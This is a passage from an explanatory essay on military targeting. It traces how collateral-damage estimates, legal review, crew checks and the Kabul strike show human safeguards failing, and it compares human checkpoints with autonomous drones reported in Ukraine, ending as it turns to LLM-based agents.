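Operations staff then validate the five vehicles as targets with help from the legal adviser. The government has declared the enemy's armed forces hostile. The brigade decides that "armour" includes troop carriers, which settles one of the questions its order left open. The vehicles are standing still, but they could reach the river in ten minutes, so stopping them would serve the operation's purpose. These judgments are sound if the vehicles are troop carriers, and nothing in the file would lead anyone to ask whether one is an ambulance.

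### Choosing a weapon and estimating the harm

In the third phase, specialists work out what it would take to create the desired effect on a target. They call this weaponeering. They use the target's size, shape and hardness, and details such as the angle at which a bomb would fall, to predict how likely a given weapon is to do the intended damage. They also consider whether the option is feasible, for example whether the force has the authority to attack in the country where the target is.

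Collateral damage estimation is a separate calculation of what else the weapon might harm, though Ekelhof reports that people often confuse the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) contains the rules and sets out five levels of analysis. Some details will have changed, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite a newer edition, from July 2024, in the syllabus for their analysts' course. The course lasts five days and includes about 12 hours of practical exercises.

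The method rests on tables of each weapon's collateral effects radius, roughly the distance within which it could harm people or objects around the target. In plain words, the levels ask the following questions, with invented answers for the farm:

| Level | Question | At the farm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Is anything civilian or protected close enough to be at risk? | The farmhouse is 60 metres from the nearest vehicle |
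| 2. General analysis for precision-guided munitions | Would guided weapons in general avoid the risk? | Some would still damage the house |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Would a particular warhead, fuse or method of delivery avoid it? | A small guided missile would reduce it |
| 4. Refined analysis | Does a closer study of the weapon's effects and the surroundings change the answer? | A stone barn shields part of the house |
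| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilians would the attack probably harm? | It depends on who is at home |

Analysts sensibly look for a less harmful way to attack before they estimate how many people the attack would hurt. If they estimated casualties first and the number was low, they might not look for a smaller weapon, although the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions whatever the number is.

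To estimate casualties, analysts use tables of population density and factors that differ by type of weapon. Regional commands agree with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, on which tables it should produce first. Ekelhof calls the result "an estimation—not a certainty", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that estimates of a weapon's effects apply only to the circumstances for which specialists made them. A small change in how a unit attacks can have unexpected results.

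The collateral damage estimate also helps determine who decides whether to strike. Regional commanders normally set the criteria for what US doctrine calls a sensitive target. A strike may meet them because it is likely to cause heavy collateral damage, because it could contaminate water or provoke a bad public reaction, or because the target is close to another country's border. When the expected collateral damage exceeds the regional criteria, the operations staff send the case to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that commanders must consider more than the estimated casualties, whether they approve a strike or send it upwards.

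US doctrine used to include an approval threshold for expected civilian casualties, called the casualty cut-off value. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that the value disappeared from doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that with such a number, people have to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a theatre of war. The Defense Department replied that its estimates are rigorous and it regularly updates the method.

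That reply does not answer Holewinski's point. Better estimates help a commander predict harm, but they do not require anyone to state in advance how much is too much. With a fixed number, however, officers may confuse a threshold for approval with proportionality, as UNIDIR cautioned.

### What the legal adviser can do

The joint force's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, explains the law of war, the rules of engagement and any agreements with the host country. The adviser also reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces, and points out problems that others may have missed, such as environmental damage. The legal adviser is one of several people who speak when the targeting board meets. Ekelhof describes the chief targeteer, the head of operations and others giving the commander the relevant information. The commander then approves each target, rejects it or suspends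 it, for instance because the intelligence is too weak.

Commanders receive legal advice on an attack but make the decision themselves. They are accountable if they attack against that advice, and they remain responsible if they follow bad advice. The legal adviser therefore has to persuade someone senior, who often wants the operation to go ahead.

Legal advice also depends on the facts the lawyer is given. A lawyer who reads "five troop carriers" in a file will correctly say that troop carriers are lawful targets. Most lawyers are not trained to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier in drone video, but they can ask how old the pictures are, whether anyone has looked for medical markings, and what happens if somebody comes out of the farmhouse. These questions are often more useful than a legal opinion, since the law in this case is clear.

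Suppose the adviser asks about the farmhouse. The analyst has seen nobody there for twenty minutes, but someone could still be inside. The brigade commander approves using the small guided missile against the five vehicles, on condition that the company checks the house and each vehicle immediately before firing.

### Errors that pass every check

Target files go out of date just as no-strike lists do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for this by giving intelligence agencies another opportunity to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if a long time has passed since validation. This works only if someone knows the facts have changed. If a school moves into an old barracks, analysts must take the building off the target list and add it to the no-strike list. If nobody reports the move, even a careful officer who checks both lists will find no conflict. A date beside each fact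 in the target folder would at least show the officer how long ago someone checked it.

Repetition can make weak evidence seem strong. Suppose an informant says that the enemy stores ammunition at a farm. One agency files a report, another summarises it without naming the informant, and an analyst cites both. The target folder now appears to contain two sources. Citation rules help only if the citations lead back to the original observation. The risk grows with the number of organisations involved, and US targeting involves many because commands borrow analysts and information from outside agencies. Vetting may not solve the problem, because several agencies can endorse a claim after reading the same report.

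Another danger is a shortage of targets. Ekelhof explains that some governments are reluctant to analyse the systems of countries with which they are at peace, so NATO could begin a war with few prepared targets and run out within days or weeks. Staff would then have to develop new ones quickly while commanders waited. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that people absorbed in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". The number of targets on a list is easier to report each morning than the quality of the evidence behind them.

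The weapons available can distort the list in a similar way. In principle, planners choose a target and then the means of attacking it, but Roorda notes that when weapons are scarce, they often choose targets to suit the weapons they have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs not to do this. They also caution that removing one target may make a whole list ineffective, since planners often choose targets for their combined effect. This advice is sound, but it gives staff a reason to keep a doubtful target. If the evidence for a target is poor, it is better to find another way to achieve the same effect.

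Estimates of civilian harm can miss people. A population table gives the usual density for a type of place, so it might suggest a handful of people at a farm. It cannot show that two families from a nearby town arrived last night and are asleep in the barn. A drone watching the farm will not have seen them either if they have not come outside. If the whole town has fled, the same error could affect every farm in the area.

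The estimate also depends on how other staff have identified the target. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to reflect that identifying the target is not mainly the collateral damage analyst's job. Leaving identification to intelligence specialists makes sense, but if they have mistaken a school for a barracks, the analyst will take the children inside for soldiers and may forecast no civilian casualties. At the farm, the analyst assumes that the fifth vehicle carries troops, and so does not count the medics and wounded soldiers inside as people the law protects.

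Assessment after the attack should reveal such mistakes, and sometimes it does. But Ekelhof points out that civilian harm can be hard to detect, particularly in an air campaign, and that finding it may require people on the ground. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the US method wherever it consistently underestimates civilian casualties. Correcting overestimates could also help commanders by removing a false reason to hold back. But analysts can correct the estimates only if someone counts the dead. If nobody visits the farm after the strike, the assessment will omit the families in the barn, just as the estimate did, and the analysts will have no reason to change either.

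## Deciding to fire, and declining to

The brigade commander's approval of the attack at the farm depends on a final check of the house and the vehicles. The missile crew makes this check, and they are the last people who can stop the attack. How much they can contribute depends on what they can see, what others have told them and how long they have.

### Six steps from detection to damage

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these steps as the method of dynamic targeting. Planned attacks go through the same steps, mostly to confirm earlier decisions but sometimes to change or cancel them.

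| Step | What people do | What can stop or delay the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something that might be a target | Staff discard it or add it to the no-strike list |
| Fix | Focus sensors on it to establish what and where it is | Its identity remains uncertain |
| Track | Keep watching it and follow its movements | They lose it and have to repeat the fix, or even the search |
| Target | Check the law, the rules and the expected harm, then choose a weapon and decide | A check fails, or the commander says no |
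| Engage | Send the order, make sure the crew understands it, and attack | The situation changes before the crew fires |
| Assess | Confirm the hit and make a first estimate of the damage | The first attack is over, but a commander can withhold a second |

The fourth step includes much of the work that takes staff days or months when they plan an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the step can take a long time, so they let staff start on it while others are still identifying the target. The time available depends on the target. If a missile launcher will drive into a tunnel in ten minutes, staff have ten minutes for all six steps. The detailed US procedures are in ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check whether the procedures set a minimum time for any step.

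An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can shorten the sequence further. It can find and identify a target almost simultaneously and then attack after what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". One aircraft may carry out every step, including the first assessment. This saves the time that units would otherwise spend passing information to each other, but it gives people outside the aircraft fewer chances to notice a mistake.

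For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance. Commanders should say which targets matter most and how much risk they will accept. In a major war, for instance, a commander might accept more danger to civilians to destroy a chemical weapon quickly. The authority to attack should go to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. These preparations can make a fast decision a good one, as long as the crew can check the remaining facts in the time it has.

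Dynamic targeting differs from self-defence, although both can be hurried. The company needs the brigade's approval to attack the parked vehicles, but could shoot back at once if soldiers opened fire from the farmhouse. A self-defence strike can also follow hours of surveillance, as one in Kabul did in 2021.

### Identifying the target

Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that an object or person is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list sight, electronic queries and analysis of a target's electronic signals among the ways to obtain it. They also expect crews to keep checking until the attack, in case something changes.

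How certain a crew must be is a separate choice. At a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021) on the Kabul strike, its commander, General Frank McKenzie, said the team had acted on "reasonable certainty". He expected later strikes in Afghanistan to require more certainty, and called this a matter of policy. If the policy changes, video that was once good enough for a strike may no longer be.

Allies also differ over when someone must identify the target. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting always requires identification during the execution of an attack. In a planned attack, the crew could therefore rely on an identification that others made earlier. Relying on an earlier identification is reasonable for a bridge, but less so for a building whose occupants can change.

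A crew can also correctly identify a vehicle as the enemy's and still be wrong to fire on it. The armoured ambulance at the farm is an enemy military vehicle, with the hull, engine and radio of one, so the crew has to ask what it is for as well as whose it is.

### What an F-16 pilot knows

The crew of a modern aircraft may not see its target. In *Autonomous weapons*, an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot's planned attack on a military compound, an illustration based largely on interviews with practitioners. The pilot flies on a cloudy night in heavy rain, and the aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

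Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact point to hit, a recommended weapon and a weather forecast. The pilot also receives a collateral damage estimate. The expected harm is low, provided that the pilot follows the precautions planners have worked out.

The pilot then finds the compound mainly by navigation. The pilot typically does not confirm it by sight, and may not need to ask for permission in flight because the risk to civilians is low. When the aircraft comes within range, the bomb's computer suggests a moment for release and the pilot presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself to the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

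The pilot knows the contents of the file and the aircraft's position, but takes it on trust that the building is a military compound, that the coordinates match it and that no civilians have moved in. The aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance also have to work. The pilot can still compare the coordinates in the aircraft with those in the file, report a fault, respond to a late radio warning, or decline to press the switch. But the pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether a family has taken shelter in the compound.

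People disagree about whether this amounts to meaningful human control. Ekelhof quotes the campaign group Article 36, which holds that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates to, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not enough. One could reply that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks both sides focus too narrowly on the operator, because control is distributed among everyone who worked on the target.

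The case shows that the person at the trigger is not always the decisive judge, though in other cases that person may still be. Ekelhof chose a case with a fixed target, a low risk to civilians and weather that hid the ground. On a clear day, a pilot looking for moving vehicles might be the only person able to see that one of them is a school bus. However, Ekelhof notes that pilots on dynamic missions may receive so little information that they do not know what type of target they are attacking. Such a pilot might see the bus clearly without knowing that it was not the intended target.

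Distributed control also has a weakness. If ten people share responsibility for an attack, each may assume that another has checked whether soldiers still occupy the compound. Distributed control works only if somebody is assigned to check and can reach the pilot in time.

### Cancelling an attack and refusing an order

Under article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The F-16 pilot above the clouds can learn very little of this without outside help. If an analyst using another sensor sees the family enter the compound, a message has to reach the cockpit before the pilot releases the bomb.

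A soldier who calls off an attack because the facts have changed is normally still carrying out the commander's wishes. A brigade commander who wants to destroy troop carriers, for example, does not want to destroy an ambulance. Refusing an order is more serious, because the soldier is saying that the order itself is unlawful.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the view that individuals have a duty to disobey manifestly illegal orders. A common example is an order to shoot prisoners, which any soldier would recognise as a crime. In its teaching material, the ICRC sets a wider duty, telling soldiers to refuse any command they believe to be unlawful. It also warns them that an order is no defence if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. The ICRC acknowledges that all this is much easier to teach than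 to do.

A soldier's ability to refuse an order protects against false information no better than the legal adviser's review did. Even a conscientious soldier ordered to attack five troop carriers would have no reason to refuse unless something suggested that one of them was not a troop carrier.

Neither Ekelhof's account nor the official summary of the Kabul investigation gives a figure for how often crews and commanders call off attacks. Anyone counting would have to decide whether to include a lawyer's objection a week before a mission, a pilot's return with unused bombs and a gunner's ten-second pause. All of these are restraint, but only some are likely to leave a record. Investigations tend to follow attacks that killed the wrong people, not attacks that someone stopped. Cases such as the next two can therefore explain how human checks fail, but we cannot use them to estimate how often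 that happens.

### When every report agrees

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, the platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had taken casualties. Ramos (2026) describes what happened next in *We Shot the Wrong People*.

Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted them and authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

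Three sources had apparently confirmed the threat, but they may not have confirmed the same thing. An intercept can show that an enemy is nearby without showing that the figures on a particular slope are the enemy. Once a tired platoon expects to see enemy fighters, a sniper may interpret movement as hostile, and the sniper's report may influence the machine-gunners. Ramos's account does not establish that the mistake arose this way, but honest people can come to agree on something false through this process. Asking where every friendly patrol was at that moment would have tested the conclusion more directly than having another person look at the same slope.

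Ramos uses the episode to argue against removing people from lethal decisions in close ground combat. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but a machine should not have made the decision. He argues that soldiers infer intent and weigh context, while machines calculate probabilities. He may be right, but his own case is weak evidence for this, since experienced soldiers who had the context still got it wrong. The case better supports his more modest proposal for software that assists soldiers, because a warning about a contradiction would have given him a reason to pause.

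### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. One of the men was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whose car the Americans had followed all day. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and US forces expected another.

In the 36 hours before the strike, according to U.S. Central Command, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of it conflicted. One recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that analysts associated with the group. As many as six drones were assigned to watch the compound, and the team began to follow the car.

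For the next eight hours, Ahmadi drove around the city, picked up and dropped off passengers, and stopped at a place that turned out to include an aid organisation's office. The team saw him receive a laptop bag, which Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says matched intelligence about the method of the airport attack. He also filled large containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the team mistook the containers for explosives.

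At 4:51 in the afternoon, he backed the car into a compound about three kilometres from the airport. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53. The team had set the missile to explode inside the car, to reduce the danger to anyone nearby, and believed there were no civilians in the area.

McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", and later in the same briefing that the team had been under "extreme time pressure". Both remarks fit the timeline. The team had watched the car for eight hours, but the car had spent only two minutes in the compound where the children died, so the surveillance had done little to establish who was there.

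The Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said reviewed the evidence and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken a direct part in the strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes his main findings on one page. Said found that those involved sincerely believed they were attacking an imminent threat, and he found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

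According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought that the intelligence itself had probably not failed, but that the team had wrongly connected it to a particular house and car. Support teams operating the aircraft could add context only through a secure chat. Studying the video carefully, Said also saw signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, although he pointed out that he was looking without the pressure of the moment.

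Outsiders cannot fully test these conclusions, because the complete report is classified and the department was investigating its own strike. The finding that nobody broke the law is especially hard to assess from a one-page summary. But the department and its critics largely agree on how the error happened. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* covers 66 partly redacted pages from Central Command's earlier investigation. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Ahmadi's family, concluded from these pages that personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality", a blunter description of confirmation bias.

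The same belief influenced the assessment after the strike. Three days later, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "all of the engagement criteria were being met", as Good Morning America (2021) reported. He cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had contained explosives. Central Command later concluded that the most likely cause was gas from a propane tank behind the car.

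The team interpreted nearly everything it saw on the assumption that this was the car in the intelligence reports. If that assumption was false, the bag, the containers and the route all became misleading at once. Eight hours, six drones and more than 60 reports therefore gave much less protection against a mistake than the same number of independent checks would have. The chance of missing a mistake could not be calculated by multiplying the chances that each check would fail, because the checks were not independent.

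A more useful check would have drawn on a source independent of the assumption. With a list of aid organisations' offices, for example, analysts might have found an innocent explanation for one of Ahmadi's stops. An analyst who had not heard about the Corolla could have described what was on the video. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, and Just Security reports that he proposed red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the prevailing view.

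Such checks take time, and waiting would have been dangerous if the car had contained a bomb. McKenzie said the car could have reached the airport in moments. But he also said US forces had closed the airport gates to reduce the danger, so an immediate strike was not their only protection. A red team might have asked how much risk watching the compound for another five minutes would add.

### The crew at the farm

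In the invented river sector, it is now half past eight, and the missile crew is on a hill two kilometres from the farm. Brigade's message describes five troop carriers, but the crew still has to look at each one.

The gunner looks at the house first. Nobody is at the windows, but washing on a line suggests that the farmer's family still lives there. The gunner then turns to the vehicles. The drone has been filming them from above, while the crew can see them from the side. On the fifth, part of a red cross shows beneath the mud, and two soldiers are carrying a stretcher towards the rear door.

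The gunner reports an ambulance. The company commander immediately suspends the attack on it, without needing brigade's permission. The other four vehicles, all troop carriers, are still lawful targets, but the nearest is fifteen metres from the ambulance. Brigade's estimate treated all five vehicles as targets and left out the medics and their patients, so brigade's approval no longer fits the facts. The commander holds fire on the troop carriers too and sends brigade the new information. An analyst adds the ambulance to the no-strike list.

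Waiting is easier because the order is meant to stop the troop carriers from crossing the river. They are parked in a farmyard, and the crew can watch the only track that leads to the river. Twenty minutes later, the four carriers set off along the track while the ambulance stays behind. Brigade makes a new estimate and approves the attack. The crew checks the track for civilians, confirms that these are the same four vehicles, and fires when they are 600 metres from the house.

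The crew had some luck, because if all five vehicles had left together at high speed, the gunner would have had only seconds to distinguish five similar hulls through the dust. The brigade commander's condition also mattered. If the message had been that brigade had confirmed five troop carriers and was waiting for the crew to fire, the gunner might have looked at the same two soldiers and thought they were loading ammunition.

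## Giving the order to a weapon that selects its own targets

Suppose the brigade in the invented river example carries out its order with armed drones that select their own targets. It launches them at six in the morning, and an officer has limited them to the river sector until noon. The officer has also chosen a target profile, the set of sensed features that makes an autonomous weapon treat something as a target. The profile is "tracked vehicle", since tanks and troop carriers run on tracks. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so nobody can contact the drones after launch.

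These settings contain the boundaries and hours from the brigade's order and a rough description of the target, but they leave out the reason for stopping the armour and the instruction to ask brigade before any attack that might harm civilians.

| Checkpoint | In the human chain | With the drones | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political mandate | The cabinet forbids attacks across the border | The cabinet decides as before, and an officer enters the border as a limit | Survives, with its limit as a fixed parameter |
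| Operation order | Commanders set the sector, the hours and the purpose | An officer enters the sector and the hours | Fixed parameter, without the purpose |
| Rule on identification | Soldiers need sight and one other means | The software needs a minimum score for a match | Fixed parameter |
| No-strike list | Analysts add the tractor and the ambulance during the morning | The drones carry the list as it stood at 06:00 | Fixed parameter |
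| Vetting | An analyst examines these six vehicles | Engineers and planners decide what counts as a tracked vehicle | Relocated for the category, disappears for each vehicle |
| Validation and legal advice | Staff ask whether attacking these vehicles is lawful and useful | Staff ask the same about tracked vehicles in the sector | Relocated |
| Harm estimate | A farmhouse 60 metres away leads brigade to choose a small missile | Planners make one estimate for the sector and fit one type of warhead | Relocated |
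| Engagement authority | The farmhouse sends the decision up to brigade | One approval covers every attack until noon | Relocated |
| Final check | The gunner sees a red cross and a stretcher | The software compares an image with the profile | Disappears |
| Power to suspend | The company commander holds fire | Nobody can reach the drones | Disappears |
| Assessment | The crew and the drone's camera observe the result | Someone must visit the farm or fly over it later | Survives, with less evidence |

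The upper levels of command keep most of their checkpoints. The weapon removes checkpoints at the tactical level, where people in a human chain look at specific vehicles at a specific time.

When a check is moved, the people doing it also have to answer a different question. In the farm example, the legal adviser could ask whether anyone had looked for medical markings on the vehicles. Before the launch, the adviser can only ask whether the enemy has ambulances built on the same hull as the target vehicles and whether the software can recognise a red cross. The answers might lead the brigade to reject the target profile, but if it accepts the profile, nobody will ask about the vehicles at this farm.

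A working radio link would restore some of the brigade's control over the drones. Staff could send them an updated no-strike list, or recall them at ten o'clock if the reinforcements were ready early. A supervisor watching the video might also stop an attack, if there were enough time before the strike.

### Six matches at the farm

At eight o'clock, one of the drones flies over the farm. Its camera detects six tracked vehicles, and all six match the profile. Within a minute or two the drones attack the four troop carriers, the ambulance with its patients, and the farmer's tractor.

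The human chain attacked only the carriers, because an analyst had removed the tractor from the list and the gunner had recognised the ambulance.

The drones did not malfunction. An engineer who inspected the software afterwards would find that it had correctly recognised six tracked vehicles inside the permitted area and before noon. The mistake was the choice of profile, and it would have the same effect at every farm in the sector with a tracked tractor. The analyst who mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier also made a serious error, but it affected only one file.

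The drones' one advantage was speed. They destroyed the carriers about fifty minutes sooner than the missile crew did. The carriers could have reached the river in ten minutes, so if they had left at once, the human chain might have acted too late.

### What a better profile could exclude

Nobody would have to use so crude a profile. The officer could add conditions, each of which would have changed the result:

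| Added condition | Effect at the farm | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has the shape of a tank or troop carrier | Excludes the tractor | The ambulance has the same shape |
| The vehicle shows no medical sign | Would exclude a clean ambulance | Mud covers the crosses on this one |
| The vehicle is at least 300 metres from any mapped building | Excludes all six while they are parked | Enemy armour is safe beside any building, and a new field hospital is not on the map |
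| The vehicle is moving towards the river | Excludes all six while they are parked | An ambulance may take the same road, and a column that stops to rest is safe |

A profile with all four conditions would have spared the tractor, the ambulance and the farmhouse, and allowed the weapon to attack the four carriers once they were on the track to the river. The human chain achieved the same outcome, but it depended on a gunner noticing a cross under the mud. Moving judgement to the planning stage can work well when planners have time to think of such conditions and the sensors can detect them.

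If the ambulance had followed the carriers down the track, it would have met every condition and the drones would have attacked it. The missile crew might have made the same mistake in the dust, but they would have had a chance to see the stretcher being loaded.

Planners cannot write an exclusion for a situation they have not imagined. A carrier's crew might climb out with their hands up. Allied soldiers might capture a carrier and drive it back towards their own lines, or the enemy might use one to evacuate wounded civilians. Planners could add a condition for each of these cases, but the drone would still have to detect when one occurred, and a camera that might pick up raised hands cannot see who is inside a closed hull.

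Each condition also lets some enemy vehicles through. If the drones spare everything near a building, enemy commanders will soon learn to park there. Before the launch, the officer has to decide how much protection to give civilians and how much armour to let escape, and that decision covers every vehicle in the sector. In the human chain, the company and brigade could decide again at each farm.

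### How much several checks are worth

A simple calculation shows what a force might lose by removing checkpoints. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often real checkpoints catch mistakes. Suppose staff or sensors nominate 100 things that are not lawful targets. If a checkpoint catches a share *c* of the wrong nominations that reach it, a share of 1 − *c* gets through. The number that gets through a series of checkpoints is 100 multiplied by the share that gets through each one.

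| Wrong nominations left after | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent checks that each catch half | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| A first check that catches half, then three that each catch 10% | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 36.45 |
| One check that catches half | 50 | – | – | – |

Removing the last three checks adds the most wrongful attacks when all four checks are independent. In that case, about 6 wrong nominations lead to attacks with all four checks and 50 with only the first, an increase of about 44. If the last three checks mostly repeat the first, about 36 wrong nominations already pass all four, so removing the later checks adds only about 14.

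Here, a check is independent if the people doing it can catch errors that people at an earlier check missed. At the farm, several checks relied on one analyst's label for the ambulance, while the gunner had a separate view of the vehicle. The drones keep a version of the staff work but remove the gunner's check, which is a change for the worse because the gunner could catch a labeling error that the staff missed.

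By the same calculation, an autonomous weapon with one check that catches half of its wrong nominations could match four independent human checks only if it made an eighth as many wrong nominations as people did. To match the four overlapping checks, it would need to make about 27 per cent fewer. A force with a poor human chain might reach this much easier standard.

Checks can also block attacks on lawful targets. If each of four checks wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the lawful targets that reached it, about 81 in 100 would remain, compared with 95 after a single check. A commander facing an armoured column could reasonably care about that difference.

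### Ten drones near Bakhmut

According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces tested fully autonomous drones that killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

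Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report based on the New Scientist article, gives the fullest account of the mission. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what the developer called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to search a stretch of the front and destroy whatever their software recognised there. Operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

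There is no video of the attack, and Kyiv has not confirmed that it took place. Officially, Ukraine requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming a target. Glavcom reports that Kokhanovskyy said the technology was not widely used because the defence ministry bans full autonomy at the final stage. He also said officials and defence companies were discussing whether to relax the ban. As a drone developer, he has an interest in the outcome of those talks, which is a reason for caution about his account. An officer from another drone regiment, who had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator involved.

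The inspection afterwards could show that soldiers were dead and a truck had been destroyed, but not what the software had identified them as or whether one of the soldiers was already wounded and out of the fight. Kokhanovskyy said his team knew that everything found in the area would be destroyed. That amounts to an order to attack without any further check of who or what the targets are. Even with no civilians in that part of the front, it would include soldiers whom the law protects because they are surrendering or badly wounded.

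### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In the second case, a Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, Kramer (2026) attributes the account of how the drone worked to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

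According to these officials and experts, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it was to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, using software trained to recognise them. It never reached the tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

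The evidence for this account varies in strength. Reporters saw the debris of two other drones of the same kind and photographed the small computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its Jetson Orin model, so some Russian drones did carry a computer capable of recognising images. Ukrainian officials also say that the drone in this account had a camera but no antenna, and that it flew with about five others, none of which sent radio signals.

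A missing antenna does not show that a drone selects its own target, since a drone programmed with coordinates does not need one either. The strongest evidence is the software. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Outsiders have not published an analysis of that code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні* reports that Reuters could not independently verify the reports of Russia using such drones.

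The number of articles about the case should not increase anyone's confidence much, because most of them, including *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), rely on the Times. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was also responding to reports when he said in September that he was horrified (*UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*, The Straits Times).

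If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station and software chose the point to hit. The three deaths resulted from a crash on the way, so they do not show that the software mistook civilians for a target. They do show the danger of having nobody who could intervene, since a pilot with a video link might have steered over the building or away from the people beneath it. Kramer also reports that, according to local air-defence officials, Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If so, the first failure was the human decision to send a weapon there, and better target recognition would only have made the attack more accurate.

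Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That fits the propane tanks, but the operators had also selected a particular petrol station, which makes the case harder to classify than the ten-drone test. Under the US definitions, someone could argue that the tanks were a specific group of targets that an operator had selected, and that the drone was therefore only semi-autonomous.

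Investigators in Zaporizhzhia apparently learned from the drone's unencrypted computer what it was designed to attack, which may be more than they would have learned from many other autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, making it hard to determine whether an attack was lawful. Even in this case, a list of target types does not show what was in the camera's view on 6 July or how the software interpreted it.

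Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have already set up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition in such drones. If planners tested their software on uncovered tanks, the results may no longer hold. The drones over the river would have the same problem if the enemy hung nets over its troop carriers.

### When the weapon's software interprets the order

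A person still writes the target profile, so if the drones attack a tractor, investigators can ask the officer who chose "tracked vehicle" what the term was meant to cover. Philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents based on large language models could remove this stage of human interpretation as well.

Such an agent combines a language model with a memory and with tools such as databases, sensors and other programs. It receives a goal in ordinary language, plans some steps, carries them out, examines the results and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that would combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle, not with software inside a single drone. She identifies four features that make them useful to armed forces and also displace human judgement:

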